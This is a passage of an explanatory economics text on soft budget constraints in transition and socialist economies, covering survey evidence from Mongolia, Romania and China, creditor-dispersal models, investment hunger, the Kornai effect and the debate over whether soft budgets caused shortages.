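James Anderson, Georges Korsun and Murrell surveyed managers of 249 Mongolian enterprises that had gone through the country's mass privatization by mid-1995, some of them still partly state-owned. They asked each manager to imagine a sudden fall in revenue that might force layoffs, and to rate how much help the enterprise would get from the government, from 0 (none) to 10 (enough to replace all the lost revenue).

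Of the managers, 73.1 per cent expected no help from the government, 13.6 per cent expected it to cover at least half the loss, and 2.4 per cent expected it to cover all of it. Managers expected much more where the central government still owned most of the shares. At almost half of those enterprises they expected some help, and at 31.3 per cent they expected the government to cover at least half the loss. Anderson and colleagues estimated that privatization had reduced the share of enterprises with soft budgets from 78 to 23 per cent.

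This is probably the best available measure, though it is ambiguous. The question begins with how likely help is, but the scale measures how much of the loss the help would cover. A manager who answers 5 may be sure of getting half the money or may see an even chance of getting all of it. Managers may also have reason to hide what they expect, for instance if they are negotiating with a ministry.

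The share of loss-making firms that close seems a more objective measure, but it also depends on recessions and on legal details such as the harakiri clause, which made the wave of bankruptcies so severe that the government withdrew the clause. A low closure rate could mean that the state rescues every failing firm, or that managers expect no rescue and many cut their costs in time to avoid closure.

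Two studies of more than 4,000 Romanian companies compared chronic loss-makers, which ran out of cash every year from 1991 to 1994, with firms that started the period badly and then recovered. The chronic loss-makers received about 50 per cent more new bank credit in proportion to their revenue and laid off fewer workers. In China, David Li and Minsong Liang studied 681 enterprises and found that those losing money did not cut surplus staff or bonuses above the legal limit, although both contributed heavily to their losses. None of these studies observed what managers believed, but it is hard to see why a manager who feared closure would have left such costs alone.

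A researcher who relied on only one of these indicators could easily draw the wrong conclusion about Hungary in 1991. Subsidies had fallen sharply, which suggests hard budgets, but unpaid bills had soared, which suggests soft ones. The number of liquidations had more than doubled in a year but was less than a quarter of the 1992 number.

### What makes a refusal credible

In the earlier worked example, the state development bank refinanced the failing project, but a profit-maximizing bank would have liquidated it, because liquidation yielded 40 and refinancing only 30. Transferring the loan to such a bank would therefore be enough to harden this budget constraint. If the land and machines fetched only 20, the transfer would not be enough, because a profit-maximizing bank would also refinance.

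**Dispersed creditors.** Dewatripont and Maskin showed how spreading capital among several lenders can help in such cases. Suppose a half-built project is worth nothing, while a finished one is worth 200 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. During the first round of funding, the bank can supervise closely, which costs 30 and gives the project an 80 per cent chance of success, or loosely, which costs nothing and gives it a 45 per cent chance. A bank with enough money for both rounds supervises closely, because the extra 35 percentage points are worth 70. The finished project then brings in 160 on average, or 130 after the cost of supervision, as before, and the bank pays the 100 for the second round.

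Now suppose the bank has only enough money for the first round and must ask another bank for the second. The other bank can't see how closely the first has supervised the project. If it believed the first bank had supervised closely, it would ask for 125 out of the 200, since an 80 per cent chance of 125 is worth the 100 it lends. The first bank would keep 75. Close supervision would then raise its expected return by 35 per cent of 75, or about 26, which is less than the 30 that supervision costs. It would therefore supervise loosely, and the other bank can work this out. Loose supervision leaves a 45 per cent chance of success, which makes the finished project worth 90, so nobody will lend 100 to finish it. A manager who has a poor project and foresees this does not apply.

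The arrangement fails if the project is worth finishing even under loose supervision. If the chance of success were 60 per cent instead of 45, the project would be worth 120 instead of 90, and the second bank would lend the 100 needed to finish it. The arrangement also fails if the second lender is a state bank that counts the manager's private benefit of 20, which raises the project's value to the bank from 90 to 110.

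Dewatripont and Maskin add that the amount of cash a lender has available matters. A large bank that has already lent out all its cash can be nearly as tough as a small bank, though it may rescue a poor project if one of its other loans pays off. A government that can print money never runs out of cash. In the second half of 1992, Russia's central bank lent enormous sums to state-owned firms close to bankruptcy, partly so they could keep paying wages.

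Where dispersal does work, competition among lenders reinforces it. A large bank known to refinance attracts poor projects and has to recover the losses from its good borrowers, so a small bank can offer those borrowers better terms. Having many creditors may also harden the budget constraint because a second round of funding is harder to arrange when more people have to agree to it.

**Competition from new projects.** A bank with 100 left to lend can refinance an old project or fund a new one, a choice Berglöf and Roland include in their theory of bank lending. Suppose that refinancing the old project brings in 130, while a new project brings in 170 if it is good and nothing if it is poor. If nine in ten new projects are good, a new one brings in 153 on average, so the bank abandons the old project. If only seven in ten are good, the average is 119 and the bank refinances. Competition from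 new projects therefore disciplines firms least where good new projects are scarce, as they may well have been in the early 1990s, when many of the applicants were old state-owned firms. This discipline disappears if the bank has enough money for both projects.

**Competition between regions.** Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland applied similar reasoning to local governments. Suppose a province can spend 100 on rescuing a textile mill, which is worth 130 to it in jobs and taxes, or on building a road, which is worth 110. It will rescue the mill. But if the road also attracts investors from other provinces who bring in another 40, the road is worth 150 and becomes the better choice. Every province then has a reason to refuse rescues, even if they all build roads and none gains investors.

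The effect depends on investors being able to move and on the province having to choose between funding the mill and attracting them. If the central government or a local branch of the central bank will pay for the mill, the province can do both. The effect also depends on who gains from the growth. Djankov and Murrell report that decentralizing government budgets seems to have reduced soft budgets in China and Mongolia but increased support for failing firms in Russia. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found a likely reason. When a Russian city raised more revenue of its own, the regional government cut its transfers by almost the same amount. A mayor in that position gains little from attracting new firms and so has less reason to let old ones fail.

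A government can also try to limit its own power to rescue firms by law. Kornai did not think it could rule out every rescue, but he wanted rescues to be rare, with criteria set by law, a fixed end date, and scrutiny by parliament and the press. He doubted that politicians would welcome such rules, because they prefer to keep their discretion. Such rules also need people to enforce them. Hungary had too few judges, receivers and accountants to handle its bankruptcies. A supplier could wait three or four months before a bailiff began to auction a debtor's property, and some creditors instead hired strong young men to visit debtors at home.

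A government's refusal to support a firm is more believable if the government can bear the consequences. Kornai thought that Hungary could begin to enforce discipline only once it had offices to pay unemployment benefit and enough private firms to replace some of the lost jobs and goods. Even then, managers needed several years of consistent refusals before they would believe that the policy had changed. Compensating workers does not help if the old support continues. From 1992 to 1994 Romania offered employees of large loss-making enterprises a year's wages to leave, but it kept financing those enterprises, and the scheme failed.

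Djankov and Murrell regard privatization as the main way to harden budgets. In one Russian study, a private firm was half as likely as a state-owned one to receive state support. Some of that difference may have existed before privatization, since governments do not choose at random which firms to sell. Privatizing the banks is a less certain remedy. The economist Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that an insolvent bank has little to lose by lending to a hopeless borrower, because the bank survives if the gamble pays off and is no worse off if it fails.

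### Evidence from the transition countries

Djankov and Murrell also tried to find out whether firms did better when their budgets became harder. They pooled 31 statistical results from about ten studies, covering the years 1992 to 1999. The studies measured performance by the growth of sales or by productivity, and they measured hardness in many different ways, so their estimates could not simply be averaged. Djankov and Murrell instead combined their *t*-statistics. A *t*-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 is usually taken as a sign that the result is not due to chance. For *M* independent results, the combined statistic is

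(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₘ) / √*M*.

Three studies with *t*-statistics of 2, 1 and 1 have a combined statistic of 4/√3, or about 2.3, so together they are stronger evidence than the first alone. Counting each study as a vote would instead suggest no effect, by two to one.

The combined statistic for the 31 results on hard budgets is 8.44, and its positive sign means that firms with harder budgets did better. The average *t*-statistic is only about 1.5, so the strength of the finding comes from how often the results agree. The combined statistic probably overstates the certainty, because the formula assumes that the results are independent, but some studies supplied several results each and two used similar samples of Romanian firms.

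Individual studies found large effects. In Bulgaria, soft budgets were associated with growth about 3 percentage points a year lower between 1992 and 1995, and Russian firms that received soft financing had labour productivity growth about 6 per cent lower than those that did not. Yet the pooled partial correlation, which measures how closely budget hardness and performance move together when other influences are held constant, was only 0.027 in Eastern Europe and 0.065 in the former Soviet countries and Mongolia. Budget hardness therefore accounts for very little of the variation in performance among firms, perhaps because the measures are crude and the firms were operating during the collapse of an economic system.

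Reverse causation is a more serious problem. Governments rescue firms that are doing badly, so rescues and poor performance would go together even if rescues did no harm. When Djankov and Murrell gave more weight to studies that tried to deal with this, the combined statistic fell to 6.81. For the former Soviet countries and Mongolia, it fell from 4.17 to 2.26, which is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. They admit that none of the studies fully solved the problem, and the weights were their own judgements.

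*Competition and enterprise performance in transition economies* (Carlin, Fries and colleagues, 2001), by far the broadest of the pooled studies, used a survey of about 3,300 firms in 25 countries and found that soft budget constraints had a broadly negative effect on restructuring and performance. It measured performance by growth in sales and in sales per employee over three years. Among old firms, ownership in itself had no significant relationship to performance, though state-owned firms had developed fewer new products.

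This seems to conflict with Djankov and Murrell's overall ranking, in which selling firms to outsiders did more good than any other reform. That may partly be because Carlin and colleagues estimated the effects of ownership and soft budgets side by side. If private owners improved a firm mainly because the state stopped rescuing it, the improvement would count mostly as an effect of budgets rather than of ownership.

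Djankov and Murrell object to how the survey measured softness. They place it among several studies that used government support as a proxy for managers' expectations without checking whether the firms receiving it were in distress. Such a measure can miss a manager who is confident of a rescue but has not needed one, and it can count a healthy firm that receives a routine subsidy. If these errors were random, they would tend to hide a real effect, which would make the negative result more striking. But firms receive support partly because they are struggling, which would tend to exaggerate the effect, and the survey's size does not correct this bias.

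Hard budgets alone may not make firms more efficient. In Mongolia, privatization greatly reduced managers' hopes of rescue, yet another study by Anderson and Murrell, with Young Lee, found wholly private firms to be 30 to 70 per cent less efficient than fully state-owned ones. Djankov and Murrell suggest that the country's backwardness or the kind of owners its firms ended up with may explain this. Managers who no longer expect a rescue may still lack the skill, money or legal protection to improve their firms.

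### The cost of a hard constraint

Unemployment in Hungary rose above 12 per cent in 1992, although firms had until recently complained of a shortage of workers. Many people who lost their jobs also lost the housing, kindergartens and medical care their employers had provided. Kornai still favoured strict discipline for the sake of efficiency, but said he would accept a slower approach if the resulting discontent endangered democracy.

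Closing a channel of support quickly can also damage firms that might have adapted. Djankov and Murrell found that import competition was associated with better firm performance in Eastern Europe but worse performance in the former Soviet countries. The second result is statistically weak, but if it is right, a sudden loss of protection discouraged some firms from restructuring.

Dewatripont and Maskin showed that even a perfectly working credit market can be too tough. They added a very profitable but slow kind of project to their model. It needs two rounds of funding, like a poor project, and lenders can't tell the two apart after the first round. Capable managers can choose between this slow project and a quick one that earns less. Other managers can only offer poor projects.

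Suppose a quick project produces a total gain of 70 for everyone involved, a slow but very profitable one produces 150, and a poor one loses 50. Eight of ten managers are capable, and the other two have poor projects. If lenders never pay for a second round, those two do not seek loans and the capable managers choose quick projects, for a total gain of 560. If lenders always pay, the capable managers choose slow projects and gain 1,200, while the other two lose 100, for a total of 1,100. Funding the poor projects is worthwhile because the same policy allows the very profitable ones to go ahead. With these figures, always paying for a second round gives a higher total whenever more than five in thirteen managers are capable.

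The economy may nevertheless get stuck with quick projects. If lenders believe that any unfinished project is probably poor, they refuse to fund it further. Capable managers then avoid slow projects, so any unfinished projects that lenders saw would indeed be poor. A single large bank willing to keep funding unfinished projects would attract all the poor projects but only some of the capable managers, and would lose money. In the model, the economy can get stuck this way even when nearly every manager is capable.

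Dewatripont and Maskin thought the two outcomes resembled finance in the United States and Britain on one side, and in Germany and Japan on the other, where large banks had closer and longer relationships with firms. They called the model highly stylized and noted research showing that German firms relied on their banks less than people commonly supposed. The objection does not depend on this comparison, because any lender that can't tell a slow success from a failure after the first round must either fund some failures or give up some slow successes.

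## How expected rescue produces overinvestment

Managers in planned economies almost always wanted to build more than they could. Kornai explained why in 1979. Managers everywhere want to expand, because a larger firm brings them prestige, influence and the satisfaction of seeing their work grow. Under a hard budget constraint they also fear failure, since a new plant that doesn't pay for itself can ruin the firm. Managers who expect a rescue lose that fear but still want to expand. The result is investment hunger, a demand for investment with no financial limit.

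Firms that expect to be rescued stop expanding only when they cannot get steel, cement or workers. Kornai therefore called socialist economies resource-constrained and capitalist economies demand-constrained, since a capitalist firm usually runs out of customers first. Nicholas Kaldor thought Britain was also resource-constrained during the Second World War and in the years just after it.

### A worked example

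Suppose a state-owned firm can invest 100 in a project that is equally likely to return 160 or 20. The return averages 90, so the expected loss is 10. A firm that bears the whole result would gain 60 or lose 80, and should turn the project down.

Now let the firm believe that someone else will cover the shortfall of 80 with probability *s*. Its expected gain is

½ × 60 − ½ × 80 × (1 − *s*) = 40*s* − 10,

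which is positive once *s* is above 0.25. If the manager also gets a private benefit of 4 from running a larger firm, the expected gain becomes 40*s* − 6 and the threshold falls to 0.15. The project is still overinvestment, because a private benefit of 4 does not make up for a loss of 10.

The table leaves out the private benefit and assumes that the firm judges the chance of a rescue correctly.

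| Softness (*s*) | Firm's expected gain | Supporter's expected cost | Highest project cost the firm would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 113 |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 160 |

When rescue is certain, the firm gains 30 and the supporter loses 40. The last column shows how much a soft budget weakens the effect of prices. A firm with a hard budget would drop the project if it cost more than 90, but a firm sure of rescue would accept any cost up to 160, because it expects to pay only if the project succeeds.

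A soft budget constraint also changes which projects a firm prefers. Suppose the firm could instead spend the 100 on a safe project that always returns 105. The safe project never needs a rescue, so it earns 5 whatever the chance of one. Once *s* exceeds 0.375, the firm therefore prefers the risky project, even though that project loses money on average.

The terms of the rescue also affect the manager's decision. Even if the firm were sure to be rescued, a manager who would be fired after a failure would avoid the project if losing the job were as bad as losing 60 or more.

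### Demand for materials

Kornai and Jörgen Weibull showed in 1983 that expected bailouts can also raise a firm's everyday demand for materials and labour. Economists now call this the Kornai effect. Stephen Goldfeld and Richard Quandt developed the idea in a series of models. Vahabi describes their basic set-up, in which a firm chooses its inputs without knowing its output or the price it will fetch. If the firm makes an operating loss, it receives a subsidy that depends partly on how much it has spent on lobbying. Goldfeld and Quandt found that such a firm can demand more inputs than one without support.

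In a simplified case, a factory pays 1 for each unit of material. Its revenue is 36 times the square root of the number of units it uses in a good year, and 4 times that square root in a bad year. Good and bad years are equally likely, and the factory has to buy its materials before it knows which kind of year it will have.

If the factory bears its own losses, it does best to buy 100 units, which gives it an average profit of 100. If the state covers every loss, the factory can ignore bad years and buys 324 units. Its average profit rises to 162, but the state pays out 126 on average, so the factory and the state together are left with 36. Any money spent on lobbying would be a further loss.

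Soft budgets do not always have this effect. Pun's *The Kornai effect and soft budget constraints* (1995) derives the conditions under which softer budgets raise input demand when subsidy rates are fixed, when they are random, and when they also depend on the firm's choices. Goldfeld and Quandt themselves found in 1993 that if both costs and revenues are uncertain, the result depends on the technology and on how costs and revenues move together. The power company in Segal's model invests too little because it expects a rescue. A soft budget lets managers do more of what they like, whether that means expanding the firm or avoiding the trouble of modernizing it.

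Goldfeld and Quandt also conceded that the firm in their model maximizes expected profit, whereas Kornai's managers wanted above all to keep their enterprises going. This difference probably doesn't weaken the case for overinvestment, because a manager who values size for its own sake would buy even more than one who cares only about profit.

### Weak response to prices

Kornai also held that firms with soft budgets give little attention to prices. In the project example, raising the cost by 10 lowers the expected profit of a firm with a hard budget by 10, but that of a firm sure of rescue by only 5, because the supporter bears the increase whenever the project fails.

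If the price of materials doubles, the unsupported factory cuts its purchases from 100 units to 25, and the supported one cuts them from 324 to 81. Both cut purchases by three-quarters, so in this case the soft budget constraint has raised demand without making it less sensitive to price in percentage terms.

Vahabi reports that in a 1996 model by Prell, soft budget constraints raise firms' demand for inputs under all the standard descriptions of production with diminishing returns, but weaken their response to prices only under narrower conditions. Where firms can easily replace one input with another, a supported firm may respond more strongly to prices, in percentage terms, than a competitive one.

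Kornai argued that if the ministry usually compensates a firm for higher steel prices, its manager has little reason to spend time redesigning the product to use less steel.

Firms could also pass the cost on to their customers. Popov (2020), in *A myth of soft budget constraints in socialist economies*, describes how Soviet machinery manufacturers, with their large and frequently changing product ranges, got around price controls by making small changes to products and selling them as "new" at considerably higher prices. Planners could not check millions of cost calculations. A customer firm that also expected rescue had little reason to resist the increase.

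### Understated costs and unfinished projects

Managers who want to invest still need approval for their projects. When applications far exceed the money and materials available, managers have a reason to understate what their projects will cost. Hungarians spoke of "hooking on to the plan", which meant getting a project started at a low stated cost and asking for the rest of the money later.

Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 90, but the manager's application puts the cost at 60. The ministry approves it, expecting to gain 30. Once the 60 is spent, the manager reports that finishing will take another 40. The ministry can now get 90 by spending 40, so the ministry pays. The bank in the Dewatripont–Maskin model funds a second round for the same reason, but here the manager has created the situation deliberately.

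A ministry that knows managers understate costs can assume that every project will cost two-thirds more than its application states. But then an honest manager whose project will cost 60 appears to be hiding a cost of 100, and may be refused. Honest managers therefore have to understate their costs as well, and the ministry can learn very little from the applications about which projects are worth funding.

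Approving too many projects at once also delays their completion. Suppose a region's builders can complete one factory a year. If they build five factories one after another, the first opens after one year and the last after five. If they start all five at once and divide their time equally, all five open after five years. The region loses ten factory-years of output, and no factory opens sooner. Late in the fifth year, the builders have put almost five factories' worth of work into unfinished factories. If they had built one at a time, this would never have exceeded one factory's worth.

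The authorities can easily cancel a factory that exists only on paper, but there is a strong case for finishing one that is half-built. Every manager therefore tries to get a project started, even if starting so many at once slows them all down.

In 1978 the Hungarian economist Tamás Bauer described how this pressure produced investment cycles in the planned economies. In the first phase, the run-up, the authorities approve many new projects. A rush follows, as the projects all need builders and machines at once and spending exceeds the plan. Shortages and trade deficits grow until the authorities halt new starts. Investment then slows while builders work through the backlog, and the authorities begin approving new projects once enough are finished. On this view, firms want to invest throughout the cycle, but the amount the authorities allow varies.

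Such cycles show that planned economies repeatedly started more projects than they could finish, but soft budgets may not have been the cause. A government that set its growth targets too high and later had to scale them back would produce much the same pattern.

Soviet industrialization is a clear case of overinvestment ordered by the leadership. Popov describes industry that the state built from the 1930s onwards without regard to world prices and costs, much of which proved unviable when it faced foreign competition in 1992. The leadership wanted those factories whether or not their directors expected to be rescued from losses. But the factories were also a policy burden of the kind Tan and Lin described, so growth targets may have softened budgets as well as raising investment directly.

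### Hungarian evidence

Hungary after 1968 offers better evidence of the effect of managers' expectations, because firms there could propose investments themselves and pay for part of them from their own savings. Kornai reported in the 1979 lecture that the state had taxed away and redistributed almost two-thirds of firms' gross profit in the long run. As a result, the 1980 balance sheets that Kornai and Matits studied show only a weak relation between what a firm earned and what it kept.

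If the state takes two-thirds of the gain from a successful project for redistribution, the firm in the worked example keeps only 20 of its 60. The bad project is then worth undertaking only if the chance of rescue is above 0.75, rather than 0.25. Heavy taxes on success therefore offset some of the effect of expected rescue. But Hungarian managers had seen practically no bankruptcies, so they could reasonably put the chance of rescue above 0.75. They could also expect untaxed private benefits from a larger firm.

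The same taxes discourage good projects. A project that costs 100 and is equally likely to return 200 or 40 gains 20 on average. But a firm that kept a third of the profit and bore the whole loss would expect to lose about 13, so it would refuse the project. It would accept if the chance of rescue were high enough. If the Hungarian government had hardened budgets but kept taxing successful firms so heavily, it would have stopped some worthwhile investment as well as wasteful investment.

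In *Tax and Expenditure Policies in Hungary*, Newbery (1993) compared the composition of Hungary's public spending in the 1970s and 1980s with the predictions of a statistical model based on 95 developing countries. Subsidies and transfers were about twice their predicted share of national income. Capital spending from the budget was less than half its predicted share, which is compatible with investment hunger because firms and banks paid for much of Hungary's investment, so the budget did not record all of it. Newbery warns that the model explains little of the variation between countries, and that Hungarian accounts counted some items twice.

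According to Newbery, high investment at first brought Hungary rapid growth, but the returns then fell and growth slowed. An overambitious investment programme later added to the budget deficit and foreign debt. Newbery suggests that when the state takes most of firms' surplus, it becomes almost impossible to reward successful investment decisions and penalize failures, and that this destroys the information needed to choose projects well.

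Falling returns fit Kornai's theory, but returns will also fall in a country that chooses every project carefully if it equips its factories so quickly that it uses up its best opportunities. A direct test would compare the projects of Hungarian managers who expected rescue with those of managers who did not, but few managers had reason to fear failure.

### Why innovation can suffer

Soft budgets can produce too many ordinary factories and too little new technology. One reason comes from Qian and Xu's theory, mentioned earlier, of why the Soviet Union relied on expert reviews. As Maskin and Xu describe it, nobody knows at the start how expensive an invention will be to develop. The innovator finds out during a first stage of research, but the investor does not. All projects then need a second payment, and the expensive ones later need a third.

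Suppose research costs 10, the first stage of development costs 40, and a finished project returns 100 on average. A cheap project needs no more money and gains 50. An expensive one needs another 80, so it costs 130 in all and loses 30. But by the time the extra 80 is due, the investor has already spent the first 50, and finishing the project leaves him 20 better off than abandoning it.

If several independent investors fund the project, they may be unable to agree on the third payment. An innovator who discovers that the project is expensive then has no reason to continue and gives up after the research stage, so the investors lose only 10. If the state is the only investor, the innovator knows that the state will make the third payment and carries on, so the state loses 30.

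An idea with a one-in-four chance of being cheap to develop earns independent investors 50 a quarter of the time and loses them 10 otherwise, an average gain of 5. If the state is the only investor, it loses 10 on average. A careful state would therefore reject the idea, though it is worth trying for anyone who can stop in time. In this example, independent investors gain on average from ideas with a chance above one in six, while the state needs a chance above three in eight. The ability to stop is worth most when the science is new and expert reviews help least.

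Kornai's lecture offers a simpler explanation, that Hungarian managers had little to gain from innovating. A manager lost little if a new product failed but also gained little if it succeeded, because the authorities would sooner or later "tap" a firm with unusually high profits. This explanation depends more on the taxing of successful firms than on the rescue of failing ones.

Vahabi doubts that soft budgets always harm innovation. Most of the formal models assume that firms make standard products, so they offer little insight into firms that create new ones. Bös and Lülfesmann (1996) modeled a product whose technology is partly unknown when work begins, and Vahabi cites research on incomplete contracts in which a soft budget can be an efficient way to develop new products. Dewatripont and Maskin's slow but very profitable projects are another reason for doubt. The Qian–Xu result therefore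 depends on expensive projects being bad ones.

### Did soft budgets cause shortage?

Kornai used investment hunger to explain the chronic shortages in socialist economies. If firms' demand for inputs has no financial limit, it will exceed any possible supply, and firms will take materials and labour that could have been used to make consumer goods. Critics accepted much of his account of how firms behaved but disputed that it explained the shortages.

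Stanisław Gomulka argued in 1985 that high enough prices would have ended shortages of consumer goods, however soft firms' budgets were. The factory example supports this. If each factory can get only 100 units of material and the price stays at 1, a supported factory tries to buy 324 units and cannot get them. If the price rises to 1.8, it would buy exactly 100. Soft budgets would then make materials more expensive without causing a shortage. The shortage comes from keeping the price at 1.

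Gomulka also distinguished between wasting resources, valued at the prices a competitive market would set, and losing money at the prices the state has fixed. The word "softness" had covered both. A coal mine that spends 80 to dig coal worth 100 wastes nothing, but if the state makes it sell the coal for 60, it needs a subsidy of 20. The subsidy would not show that the mine was inefficient or that it was adding to a shortage.

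Kornai (1985), in *Gomulka on the Soft Budget Constraint*, replied that firms bargain with the authorities for outside help, such as subsidies, tax exemptions and permission to raise prices. A firm facing higher input prices can therefore ask to have the increase covered. If the authorities always agreed, higher prices would not reduce firms' demand, and no price would end the shortage.

That is a good answer for goods that only firms buy, such as machine tools. But Gomulka's claim was about consumer goods, and Kornai himself regarded households' budgets as hard, since a family cannot expect the state to pay for what its wages do not cover. Raising the price of meat would therefore have shortened the queue for it. Both households and firms buy some goods, such as cement. When the price of these goods rises, households stop buying first, because a firm can pass the bill to its ministry.

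Qian's *A Theory of Shortage in Socialist Economies* (1994) models goods that both households and firms buy. A state bank cannot commit to refusing further loans to bad projects, and shops cannot tell households from firms. At a market-clearing price, too many bad projects would start, and their managers would buy up goods that households wanted. The state can limit the damage by keeping the price low enough to create a shortage because, as Maskin and Xu explain, a second loan is of no use to a manager who cannot find anything to buy with it.

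In the earlier example of the state development bank, managers with poor projects applied only if their chance of finishing was above one third. If the bank always refinances but a cement shortage cuts that chance to one in four, they do not apply. Consumers also face the shortage, but they may be better off than if they had to compete with the poor projects for cement.

Qian's model therefore keeps the link between soft budgets and shortage, but shortage serves a purpose in it, whereas Kornai explained shortage as an unwanted result of firms' demand. The model shows that low prices could do some good in an economy with soft budgets, but it doesn't show why governments kept them low. Governments also feared unrest if food prices rose, and officials who controlled scarce goods could take bribes from buyers.

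**Firms as buyers and sellers.** Bajt (1991), in *Irrelevance of the Soft Budget Constraint for the Shortage Phenomenon*, rejected the link between soft budget constraints and shortage. Bajt argued that Kornai's theory implicitly puts firms under one set of price rules when they buy inputs and another when they sell their output, which makes no sense because every firm does both. A steelworks, for example, buys coal from a mine and sells steel to a tractor factory. In Bajt's view, excess demand can arise only when workers and managers put in less effort than they contracted for without a matching fall in pay. If they earn 100 but produce goods worth 90, they can try to buy 10 more than there is. On this account, firms' demand for inputs only appears unlimited, because they order extra when they cannot rely on deliveries.

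Bajt's point about deliveries is persuasive, and it explains why firms hoarded materials they had no immediate plans to use, which investment hunger alone does not. But a firm that had to pay for its own stocks would limit them. Unreliable deliveries give a firm a reason to hoard, and a soft budget lets it do so cheaply. The argument about price rules is weaker, because even if the same rules fixed all prices, a steelworks that expected a rescue could still order more coal than its sales would pay for.

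Popov goes further than the other critics and denies that soft budgets were widespread in socialist economies. Popov argues that if most firms had spent more than they earned, the state would have run large deficits and prices would have risen quickly. But the Soviet budget deficit was only 1 to 2 per cent of national income in 1980–85. Inflation was below 5 per cent a year until 1987, even including hidden inflation, which appears as a growing gap between demand and supply at fixed prices. Households saved a fairly stable share of their income, about 5 per cent, from 1970 to 1985, which suggests that shortages were not forcing them to save.

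Popov concludes that the state subsidized some industries at the expense of others, as all governments with an industrial policy do. Soviet subsidies came to 13.7 per cent of national income in 1989, but most of them kept food prices low. Budget subsidies to heavy industry, where one would expect the strongest demand for investment, were only 0.8 per cent.

These figures show that the Soviet state could pay for its rescues, but a budget constraint can be soft without a government deficit. In 1980 the Hungarian state took more from firms in taxes than it gave them in subsidies, yet it kept the loss-makers open. It also matters little that only some firms received help at any one time, because the others could still expect help if they needed it, just as everyone in a town may have fire insurance though only a few houses burn down each year.

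Some of the support also did not appear in the subsidy figures. Popov mentions that Soviet planners raised the prices of fuel, raw materials and farm products every five to ten years to make the industries producing them profitable again. For a firm making losses, such a price rise is a rescue at its customers' expense. The ratio of prices at farmers' markets, which followed supply and demand, to the controlled prices in state shops rose 2.4 times from 1950 to 1985. Some of that increase reflected better quality at the markets, but it also suggests that shoppers could not get all the food they wanted at state prices.

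The strongest evidence on the dispute comes from countries that freed prices. Russia did so in January 1992, while its central bank was still lending to firms close to bankruptcy. Popov describes budgets in Russia and many of its neighbours as much softer in the 1990s than before, with inflation of hundreds or thousands of per cent a year. The excess demand mainly raised prices, whereas shortages should have worsened if soft budgets were enough to cause them. This supports Gomulka and suggests that chronic shortage required fixed prices as well as soft budgets. Kornai had already stated his claim more cautiously in 1986, writing that softness can generate excess demand under certain conditions.

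A further criticism, from *János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism*, is that soft budgets result from the deeper problem of deciding what to produce without markets. A government that closed every loss-making firm without solving that problem would close some useful ones, including Gomulka's coal mine.

This criticism leaves the investment argument largely intact. In the worked example, a one-in-four chance that someone else will cover the loss is enough for the firm to choose a project that loses 10 on average, even without fixed prices or a shortage.

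## Investment by state-owned firms in China

China is the largest test of the theory outside a fully planned economy. From 1978 the government gradually replaced central planning with markets, but it kept many of the largest firms and most of the banking system. By the 2000s, state-owned firms were competing with private ones while borrowing from banks that the state owned or controlled. Researchers can therefore compare firms that expect support with firms in the same economy that mostly do not, which was hardly possible in Hungary.

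China also invests a large share of its income. *Does China overinvest?* (Ding, Guariglia and Knight, 2012) puts fixed investment at an average of 33 per cent of GDP since 1978 and 39 per cent over the most recent decade it covers. Economists disagree about how much of this was overinvestment and how much of the overinvestment came from soft budgets.

### The first reforms

Before 1978, a Chinese state-owned firm received its budget from the government and handed back everything it earned. Hu, Lin and Yan (2021), in *Incentives, Policy Burdens and Supervision Intensity*, describe how Sichuan province began to change this in October 1978, when it let six firms keep part of their profits and sell some goods outside the plan. More than a hundred firms joined the experiment the following January. In the first half of 1979, industrial profits in the province rose 17 per cent from a year earlier,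 and those of 84 pilot firms rose 26 per cent. In July the central government decided to extend the reform to the whole country.

The national results were much worse. The profits and taxes of industrial state firms fell steadily as a share of their output. Total losses among loss-making firms stayed roughly constant in the early 1980s and then rose sharply. Many managers reported less profit than their firms had made and spent the difference on themselves. Those who invested tended to expand their firms without making them more efficient.

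Hu and colleagues blame policy burdens, which obliged the state to cover losses whose causes it could not identify. Officials could watch a few pilot firms closely enough to keep managers honest, but not the whole state sector. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot firms may also have been better to begin with. Either way, the reform let firms keep more of their gains while the state still covered their losses, a combination that makes risky investment more attractive.

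Theodore Groves and colleagues surveyed 769 state firms in four provinces and found that productivity grew by 4.5 per cent a year between 1980 and 1989. Hu and colleagues report that stronger incentives for workers led to higher productivity and more investment, but not higher profits or lower subsidies. In *Decentralized Socialism and Macroeconomic Stability*, Fan and Woo (1992) used a survey of 300 state firms and concluded that efficiency had declined from 1984 to 1988. In their view, firms had always tended to overinvest, and decentralization allowed them to act on this tendency, which helped push up inflation. The two studies differ on productivity, but neither found that the reforms had improved the state's finances.

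Li and Liang (1998), in *Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint*, found that losses at the 681 enterprises mentioned earlier would have been almost 40 per cent smaller between 1980 and 1994 without surplus labour. Investment with below-average returns also added significantly to these losses.

Surplus labour is a different kind of waste from overinvestment, and the government had often asked for it. A below-average return is also weak evidence of overinvestment, since some investments must earn less than the average even if they all cover their costs. Stronger evidence is that firms did not become more careful about investments with below-average returns once they were losing money.

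In the mid-1990s the government adopted a policy of "reinvigorate the big, let go of the small". It allowed small state firms to go bankrupt or be sold to private buyers, and concentrated on large ones, mostly in finance, industries important to national security, and monopolies that supplied other industries. This hardened the budget constraint for many firms, but those still under state control had good reason to think the state wanted to keep them.

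### Returns to capital

If capital went wherever it earned most, returns would tend to even out between firms, because those with high returns would attract more money. David Dollar and Shang-Jin Wei tested this in 2007 with a survey of more than 12,000 firms in 120 Chinese cities, covering 2002 to 2004. They used two measures of return:

average return = value added / fixed assets

marginal return = (value added − wages) / fixed assets

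Value added is the value of a firm's output minus the cost of the goods and services it buys from others. The second measure is meant to show what an extra unit of capital would earn, but it does so only under strong assumptions. Dollar and Wei concluded that putting too much capital into inefficient state firms cost China about 5 per cent of GDP.

Ding and colleagues applied the same measures to 100,112 industrial firms from 2000 to 2007. Their averages for three kinds of owner, all as percentages of fixed assets, were:

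| Main owner | Investment per year | Average return | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 2.6 | 55.3 | 19.6 |
| Private | 9.9 | 101.1 | 47.6 |
| Foreign | 8.9 | 118.8 | 47.3 |

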